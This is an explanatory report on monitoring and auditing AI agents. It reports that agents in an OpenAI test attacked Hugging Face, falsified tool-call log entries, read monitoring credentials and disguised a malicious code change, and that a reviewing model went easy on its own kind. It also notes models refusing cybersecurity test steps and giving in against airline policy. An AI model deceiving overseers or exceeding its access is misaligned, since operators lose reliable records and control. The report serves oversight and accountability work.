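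Alternatively, OpenAI may count a log as affected only if someone changes an entry after the software has stored it. The two reports would then agree, since neither found such a change. But the statement would reassure an operator less than it seems to, because a false entry misleads a monitor whether or not anyone edited it later. Or OpenAI may not yet have observed the 96 cases when it wrote the sentence, which covers only attempts it had observed.

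Neither report settles the question. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the agreed scope of their work. OpenAI could settle it by publishing what its graders' and monitors' logs contain for the tool calls in the 96 transcripts. If those logs show the commands that actually ran, the statement is true in the sense that matters to an operator.

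The reports also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI writes mainly of agents that looked for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled around 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30% in the solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and their AI assistants made errors elsewhere. Still, only the chain of thought could help to identify the motive, because an agent that downloads a private dataset leaves the same entry in an event log whether it wants the scorer or the solutions.

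The reports agree about the target of the tampering. OpenAI, too, found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

### Keeping records where the agent cannot write

The July records support storing logs outside the agents' environment. Agents changed the logs inside it, but no one has found a successful change to entries already stored elsewhere. Storage elsewhere still did not guarantee true entries, because the agents could interfere with the system that carried out their tool calls. An operator therefore has to protect the source of the entries as well as the stored copies. The recorder between decision and action, described earlier, should run outside any machine the agent might take over, and the operator should compare its entries with a record made where the action takes effect.

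Such a comparison helped OpenAI to recognise the incident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. The agents had access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so its records were not beyond their reach either, but the two companies had found the same details separately.

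Passwords and keys need the same separation as the records. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity, which turned out to come from agents. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, and the alert had gone out more than two and a half hours earlier.

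The operator's own repairs can also put evidence at risk. After the 5 July alert described earlier, OpenAI replaced the affected package store with a new, empty one. Wijk and colleagues write that this erased all the messages on the board the agents had been using. OpenAI says it preserved the old store's data, so the messages may survive there. The investigators saw none of them and had only one transcript from before the change.

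OpenAI is adding several layers of protection to its research systems. It will run high-risk code in virtual machines, which separate an agent more firmly from the underlying computer, and add sensors on the host machines to detect unusual behaviour. Its report also calls for controls that are independent of each other. Independence matters more than the number of records. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of falsifying any one record unnoticed. If it has to falsify two records with separate software, storage and keys, its chance falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If one administrator's password opens every record, the chance stays at 20%, however many copies the operator keeps.

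## Can reviewers find what matters in very large records?

Separate storage and keys protect a record, but reviewers still have to find the important entries in it. Wijk and colleagues had six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and more than 60 working years to read them all.

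Reviewers of very large records must either leave most of the text unread or have a program read it. They will miss things either way, but they can estimate roughly how much with simple arithmetic.

### Reading a sample

Suppose one in 1,000 of the pharmacy agent's transcripts contains a fault. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's training error, a pharmacist who recognises every fault has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, and has to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the pharmacist recognises only half of the faults, the chance after 1,000 transcripts falls to 39%, and reaching 95% takes about 6,000.

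Finding one fault is also weak evidence of how common faults are. If the pharmacist finds exactly one in 1,000 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. An agent that places one order a night could therefore have anywhere from about one fault a century to two a year.

Reviewers can do better by choosing some transcripts deliberately. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, suggests looking at runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and rare but important categories. Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 100,000 past orders are faulty, and 60 of those are among the 2,000 orders with the most unusual quantities. Reading 100 of those 2,000 at random gives about a 95% chance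 of finding at least one faulty order.

The other 40 faults are among 98,000 orders that look ordinary. The pharmacist would have to read about 7,000 of these orders for the same chance of finding a fault. A review that covers only unusual orders will probably never find these 40 faults. The hospital also can't use the 3% fault rate among unusual orders as the rate for all orders.

### Scanning everything

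A scanner, a program that searches transcripts for specified behaviour, can cover the whole record. Suppose it checks 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and that it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | About 1,000 | About 998,990 | 999,990 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real because harmful actions are so rare. The scanner is still very good, since it is 900 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.001). At two minutes each, a person could check all the alarms in about 34 hours, while checking every action would take over 33,000. Knight Capital's staff did not read even 97 emails, and this saving depends on the reviewer still paying attention after hundreds of false alarms.

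The false alarms also spread across many transcripts. In the coding study described earlier, a task averaged about 1,300 events. If the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of events, each independently of the others, about 73% of transcripts that long will contain at least one false flag. An operator who has a person read every flagged transcript in full would save little work.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, about eight real alarms and ten false ones remain. But the two checks together catch only 81% of the harmful actions. The calculation also assumes that they make different mistakes, and a second pass by the same model may repeat many of the first pass's errors.

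The harmful action that the scanner missed is much harder to find. A person who reads 1,000 unflagged actions at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Dubois and colleagues rightly advise reviewers to check unflagged cases, but these checks reveal the miss rate only if the behaviour is fairly common.

### A procedure for analysing logs

The guide by Dubois and colleagues sets out seven steps, and Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles that largely agree with them. Reviewers start with the question they want to answer, because it determines which errors they can tolerate. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that delete databases. Such events are rare, and a person can easily dismiss a false alarm, so the reviewer should focus on avoiding misses. If the hospital wants to know whether faulty orders have become more common, it has to limit both false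 alarms and misses.

The reviewer then checks that the log contains what the question requires, such as the instructions an agent may have broken. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs from their example, which suited their purpose, but an operator investigating failures might want to keep those runs, since a run may have stopped because something went wrong.

Before building a scanner, the reviewer should read some transcripts in full. Dubois and colleagues show why with a set of cybersecurity tests on which models scored unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that the models had refused to carry out key steps, often calling them too dangerous. The scores therefore understated what the models could do. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

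They therefore wrote a rubric, a set of definitions that a language model could apply to each transcript. It had four categories: an honest attempt, a partial refusal that still led to progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoided the task, and a persistent refusal. In the first trials, the scanner sometimes tried to continue the cybersecurity task instead of judging the transcript, so they made its instructions clearer. Their guide also recommends having the scanner explain its judgement before giving a label and cite the passage it relies on, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

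Next, people label a set of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers, and the reviewer compares their labels with the scanner's. In a test on 400 samples, the refusal scanner matched the human label 99.0% of the time across the four categories, although it is unclear from the guide which of two models achieved this. The comparison also showed that the rubric didn't cover cases where a model abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so Dubois and colleagues added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and retested the scanner against the same labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final test on transcripts that weren't used to write the rubric, because a rubric can fit its own examples too closely.

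Such a result is good enough for a behaviour as common as refusal was in those tests, but much less useful for a rare one. Even if all 400 samples had been harmless and the scanner had flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, which would mean more than 7,000 false alarms across a million actions. Dubois and colleagues list as open questions how large a validation set should be and how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer.

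The reviewer should run the scanner on the whole record only after validating it. If the operator later changes the scanner's model, the reviewer has to validate the scanner again, because another model may apply the same rubric differently.

### The airline test

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test in which they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of 50 tasks. They first looked for tasks where agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and the more capable agents did relatively badly. That pattern suggests a fault in the task, since a hard but fair task should favour the better agents. They then gave two language models the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, and asked whether the agent deserved to pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

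In nine of the faulty tasks, the official answer contradicted the airline's written policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average success rate from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of only about 1.6% on the faulty ones. The score was bound to rise because the search had started from tasks that agents nearly always failed, so the case for the higher figure depends on the hand checks.

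A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks, so the language models can be compared with a second group of people.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Not flagged by them | Faulty tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |

The table treats the hand checks by Kirgis and colleagues as correct. Measured against them, the models missed fewer faulty tasks than the Amazon team did but wrongly flagged many more sound ones. The models are therefore useful for listing tasks for people to check, but not for deciding which tasks to remove. They may have missed more faulty tasks than the table shows, however, because Kirgis and colleagues did their hand checks after they had the models' first results.

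The two human teams agreed on 82% of the tasks, only slightly more than the 80% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kirgis and colleagues. Because the teams disagreed with each other on the rest, a scanner can't match both perfectly. Some of its apparent errors may be cases that the rubric doesn't settle.

The logs also showed behaviour that the test scores did not reflect. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent for something the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal test scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but an airline would want to know about such a difference before choosing between the two models.

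Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that a language model reading long logs raises the same doubts as the agents it reviews. They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also argue that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from running more tests. The airline case supports their position for narrow questions, when reviewers use a written rubric and people check the results.

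### People checking agents' work

Human labels are the standard for testing scanners, but people miss a lot too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants saw a trace of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots.

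In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The participants and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the trace listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

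The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The pharmacy agent's process would also look reasonable in a flowchart, which would not show that the stock figure was false.

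For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked a checklist to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
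| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because they rejected fewer correct answers. The interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. Participants could also use the web, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. The new interface made the agent's account easier to read but did not check it against an independent record. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own claims, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. These ticks may have increased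 participants' misplaced confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest.

Programmers have similar difficulties. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed people supervising agents through 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects, faults that produce no error message. Participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. In 23 attempts, their checks stayed generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without specifying what to look for. Even when a check produced evidence of the defect, participants did not always deal with it.

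Experienced developers also rely on shortcuts. In interviews with 17 of them, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut works only for faults the tests cover. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 13 of them named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. They still did not want to watch constantly, and 11 preferred to check in at important milestones.

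Attention may also fade over a long task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as their task went on. Less attentive reviewers may miss errors. *SWE-chat* (2026), which presents the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, reports that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users typically catch errors only when they actively inspect the output.

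### Language models as investigators

In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues had to delegate far more than labelling single transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, follow up on what it found and write reports, often with one copy of the model managing many others. OpenAI provided the model credits for free, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth over the six days.

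The investigators ran 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, then wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

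The searches produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reports were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from two of the searches, one on large joint projects and the other on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

The models also made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One model left out a large amount of data when preparing an early version of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found.

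Some mistakes arose because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The model's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that their impressions may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Someone who reads only the summary can't correct for this, because they can't see that the judgement is missing.

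The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident. Its copies made up about 5% of the agents involved, and they had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have detected one. They could not rule out that reading about agents working together had made the model more likely to protect them. A model may also judge its own kind leniently without intending to protect it. Dubois and colleagues note that language models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

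A reviewing model from another developer would have removed the most direct conflict of interest, but it could still have dropped data from a figure or misread a transcript. So could the adjudicator that accepted most of the claims human coders rejected. Having people check the model's findings against the original entries is a more general protection.

Wijk and colleagues reply that, in the time they had, a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible". This is convincing, given how long the transcripts would take to read. But it shows only that an investigation of this size and speed needed the models, and the models' conclusions still need checking.

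When a search reports a false tool-call entry, a person can open the transcript and see that the recorded result does not fit the command. The finding that at least 96 transcripts contained such entries therefore depends little on trusting the model. The finding that no agent tried to alert a person is harder to check, because the search could have missed such attempts and the investigators' description of the searches gives no miss rate.

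Their experience suggests that the rate can be high. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators added a search for transcript tampering only after follow-up analysis turned up some examples, and that search led to the 96 cases. This fits the argument by Kirgis and colleagues that models do better with specific questions, but the investigators first had to learn which question to ask. When they told a model to look for anything interesting, it found some useful examples, but many of its claims did not hold up.

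### Testing reviewers with known faults

An operator can't tell from an ordinary review how much the reviewers missed, because nobody has a list of everything there was to find. The operator can create such a list by planting known events in copies of real transcripts. The reviewers should not know which transcripts contain planted events or how many events there are. After the review, the operator counts how many of the planted events the reviewers found.

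The test needs enough planted faults to be informative. If a scanner finds nine of ten, its true catch rate could be from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it finds 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. To support a claim that the scanner wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of harmless transcripts, the operator also needs to run it on about 3,000 of them without a single false flag.

Published results should give the miss rate separately for each kind of fault, for short and long transcripts, and for faults near the beginning, middle and end. A single average could hide the fact that a scanner finds every deleted file but overlooks most false reasons. People, models, and people working with models should take the same test with the same time limit. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in effect measured the miss rate for people on one kind of task, in which they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers.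 A miss rate for the 12 searches in the Hugging Face investigation would show how much weight to give to what they did not find.

Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the same few people invent them all. Operators can make the test more realistic by including real faults that were discovered in other ways, such as the pharmacy order that someone noticed when the pallets arrived. The transcripts with falsified tool calls could serve the same purpose. They would be a demanding test for the next scanner because an early search missed this behaviour.

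Two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one search finds 40 faults and another finds 30, and 24 of the faults are on both lists. The second search found 24 of the 40 faults on the first list, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all faults, there are about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 46 different faults, so about four are still missing. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to overlook the same faults, as two copies of one model probably would. A keyword search and a language model, or a model and a person, are more likely to miss different faults.

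## Who keeps the records, and who can demand to see them?

Reviewers can find faults only in records that the keeper lets them see. In the dispute over the 4,200 vials, the hospital has the stock database and the wholesaler has the order book, but the agent's transcript, which would show whether the vendor's default settings caused the order, may be on the vendor's servers. If the vendor can't find the transcript, or sends only the completion report, the hospital is no better off than if nobody had recorded anything. A court might also assume that the vendor's software worked properly unless the hospital can show otherwise. Similar problems have occurred in real cases.

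### The presumption that a computer was working

The Post Office, a state-owned British company, introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster, the person who ran the branch. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's figures. That is over 50 a year, compared with about six a year before Horizon.

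Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which built the system, could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more with an Act in 2024.

These prosecutions were easier because criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed since 2000 that a computer was operating correctly. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it was working. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred statements produced by a computer unless the party relying on them showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected their accuracy. The Ministry of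 Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) says that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that the section be repealed.

The Post Office had supported the change. In its response to the Law Commission's 1995 consultation, it called the old rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*.

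The presumption that the computer was right is dangerous even for software that usually works. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 branches have a shortfall because of theft, and that the software creates a false shortfall in 0.5% of the others, or about 50. The accounts are right in 99.5% of branches, but only 10 of the 60 shortfalls, or 17%, come from theft. A court that relies on the presumption would accept all 60 as real.

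In law, a defendant needs only to raise a doubt about the software, but subpostmasters had no direct access to the data that could support one. Fujitsu kept detailed audit data on each branch's transactions. The Post Office could order extracts but often prosecuted without them.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the wrongful convictions more on the Post Office's deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence than on the presumption, and points out that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is true, but the presumption allowed the Post Office to win cases without examining its own system. A rule like section 69 would at least make a prosecutor collect evidence of reliability, which the defence could then test.

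Bringing section 69 back unchanged could slow the courts, because computer evidence is now common in cases of fraud, sexual offences and driving offences, and someone would have to prove each time that the computer worked. The old wording might even cover text messages. In its call for evidence, which ran from January to April 2025, the ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and to exclude what a device merely records, such as photographs and breathalyser readings. This distinction is hard to apply to an agent's event log. Software generated the forecast of 600 vials a day, but the entry "order sent, 02:15" arguably only records an event, so such a reform might leave the presumption in place for many event logs.

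In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to reinstate section 69, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). JUSTICE, a law reform charity, argues in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that such a safeguard will matter more as AI output and deepfakes reach the courts. The presumption still applied when the House of Lords returned to the subject on 10 March. By then peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, and one complained that this would leave the presumption itself unchanged.

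In the March debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron raised a practical problem for any reform when she asked how people harmed by a computer error could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Lord Beamish said that when he first raised the case of Capture, an earlier Post Office system that ran from floppy disks, the Post Office had no information about it, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked. The Post Office is now opposing the first Capture appeal.

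### Crash data that the manufacturer said it could not find

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in the Florida Keys. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver admitted he was distracted, so a central question in *Benavides v. Tesla* was how much Autopilot was also to blame.

The car's computer recorded the crash. An April 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes how such data is usually handled. The computer gathers the relevant data into a package called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla, which unpacks the files and distributes them across its servers. The plaintiffs compared the computer to an aircraft's black box, but this recording went to the manufacturer instead of a government investigator.

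Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the upload took place within about three minutes and that the car then deleted its own copy. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes this as standard practice at the time. The deletion left Tesla with the only easily readable copy.

Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to greentheonly, a hacker who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before. He worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate that can be examined without changing the original. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), quoting the Washington Post, reports that he found the key data within minutes. The computer had marked it for deletion but had not yet overwritten it. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after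 the crash.

The Spokesman-Review reports that the judge, Beth Bloom, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, though she ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it. Electrek goes further and describes Tesla's behaviour as years of deception. Whether or not the failure was intentional, the family got the record only because the car's computer survived and they found someone with the rare skill to read it.

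The confirmation of receipt was valuable because it showed that Tesla had once had the file. A hospital could ask its vendor to send a similar receipt for each stored transcript. The receipt wouldn't show why the agent ordered 4,200 vials, but the vendor couldn't plausibly claim that the transcript had never existed.

In August 2025 a jury held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case*, 2025). Judge Bloom had refused to set the verdict aside by 20 February 2026 (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions*, 2026). As of 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness and not a defect caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M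 Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla had earlier called the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue", so the court may decide the appeal without settling who should have produced the data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Laws can require logging before anyone needs the records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and supervise its use.

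Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 describes what the logs are for but not which fields they must contain. A provider could therefore overlook a field that later turns out to matter, like the approval field missing from the pharmacy's log.

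Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (which develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation using it) must each keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If a vendor runs everything on its own servers, its customer may have no logs to keep.

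Under Article 21, a public authority with a reasoned request can obtain the logs that a provider controls. None of these articles gives the same right to a customer or to someone the system has harmed. They would have to rely on a contract, other legislation or a court, as the plaintiffs did in the Tesla case.

The EU has also postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The pharmacy's agent probably falls into neither group, because ordering stock is not a listed use. If so, the hospital would have to secure its logs by contract.

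### Two unfinished standards

Article 12 doesn't mention protection against alteration, so a log that anyone could edit might still satisfy its wording. Technical standards could fill this gap, including ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, and EN 18229-1, a European one written with the AI Act in mind. Neither was final on 5 June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment.

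The European standards body CEN lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for its version of ISO/IEC 24970. Even if both are published on time, companies will have only about six months before the first deadline. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. This presumption applies to the product's design and doesn't mean that each log entry is true.

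So far, neither draft clearly requires that alterations to a log be detectable. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of EN 18229-1, has a clause headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", and the summary of CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, lists secure storage and access controls. These measures can keep outsiders away from a log without stopping its keeper from changing it. A hash chain, with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere, would make such changes detectable, but complying with either standard may not require one.

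The European draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", but here it means that a record has not changed since it was made. A buyer who asks a vendor for "integrity" should therefore say which meaning they intend.

The European draft has a stricter rule for keeping logs than the six-month minimum. If a foreseeable hazard could cause irreversible harm, providers would have to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which could help when harm takes years to appear. But the draft defines traceability by what a provider or a competent authority needs to verify, a definition that doesn't mention customers or injured people.

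### An inquiry on agreed terms

Outside investigators can also gain access by agreement. Wijk and colleagues examined the Hugging Face breach on terms METR and Redwood Research had negotiated with OpenAI. They took no payment. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July 2026. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

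The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The resulting report therefore covers the agents in detail and the company much less. An operator who wants to prevent a similar breach would need to know about both.

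The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what it could provide. The original plan allowed only two days on site. If the inquiry had ended then, the investigators would have seen only the first, much smaller set of transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and supplied the larger set, but another company could have kept to the original plan. The investigators praised OpenAI's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

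OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. To show readers whether redactions affected the findings, the investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text noted it. One of these notes is about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model behind most of the attack. Readers can see from the note that something was removed but not what it was, just as a gap in numbered log entries shows that an entry is missing but not what it contained.

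### Access like that of air-accident investigators

METR wants outside investigators to have much more access than the Hugging Face investigators received. The Decoder describes METR's proposals.

| Access METR proposes | Access in the Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but not the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents |
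| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, some incomplete, which OpenAI supplied |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |
| Independent leadership, or at least a thorough independent review | Independent investigators, with a scope set by agreement |

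OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the internal model either, so the restriction did not apply only to the investigators. It still meant they could not test whether the model would behave similarly in another setting. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, the investigator in charge of an air accident doesn't need the airline's permission to examine the wreckage and has unhampered access to all relevant records, including the flight recorders. The investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Manufacturers and airlines can contribute expertise, but they don't choose the questions. The case for similar powers over AI incidents is strongest when a company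 has something embarrassing to hide, because it is then least likely to agree to a voluntary inquiry.

The comparison is imperfect because a plane crash is hard to conceal, while only the company that keeps the logs may know that an AI agent has misbehaved. A right to investigate would achieve little unless companies also had to look for serious incidents and report them. METR's proposals therefore begin with systematic tracking.

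Companies also have reasons to limit access that apply less to a flight recorder's readings of speed and altitude. Transcripts can contain customers' personal data, passwords and attack methods that work. Davies and Bearman note that a chain of thought sometimes includes dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer, and that competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models. Details of a model's design are also commercially valuable, and Anthropic has warned of a high risk that they could leak inadvertently. It says it would still generally try to share them with evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment.

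Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders, such as government bodies, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. This has some precedent. For METR's earlier risk report, the participating companies shared raw chains of thought under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may do so when an evaluation requires them.

These concerns justify restrictions on who reads the records and what they publish. They are a weaker reason to let the company decide which questions an investigator may ask. In aviation, for example, investigators can hear cockpit voice recordings in full, but authorities protect the recordings from general publication. A similar arrangement here would still leave some risk of leaks, which grows with each additional reader, so the most sensitive technical details might have to stay with a very small group.

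### What three developers disclose

Everyone else has to rely on what developers choose to publish. Davies and Bearman audited disclosures made up to mid-October 2026 and gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same ratings, most of them partial. A partial rating usually means the developer tested only one area or method, published the result in a research paper instead of the model's system card, or gave a summary instead of the raw data.

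| What outsiders want to know | What the developers disclose | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reasoning exists as text and the model needs it | Some access for evaluators on agreed terms | Regular access to raw reasoning and design details |
| Whether people can read it | Evidence from all three, with Google DeepMind closest to the proposed measure | A shared definition of legibility |
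| Whether it is faithful | Test results from Anthropic and OpenAI, and separate research from Google DeepMind | A full set of tests from any developer |
| How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Results from each developer's own tests | Common tests and monitoring arrangements |
| How much it adds to the actions alone | Full results from all three | Common tasks and measures |

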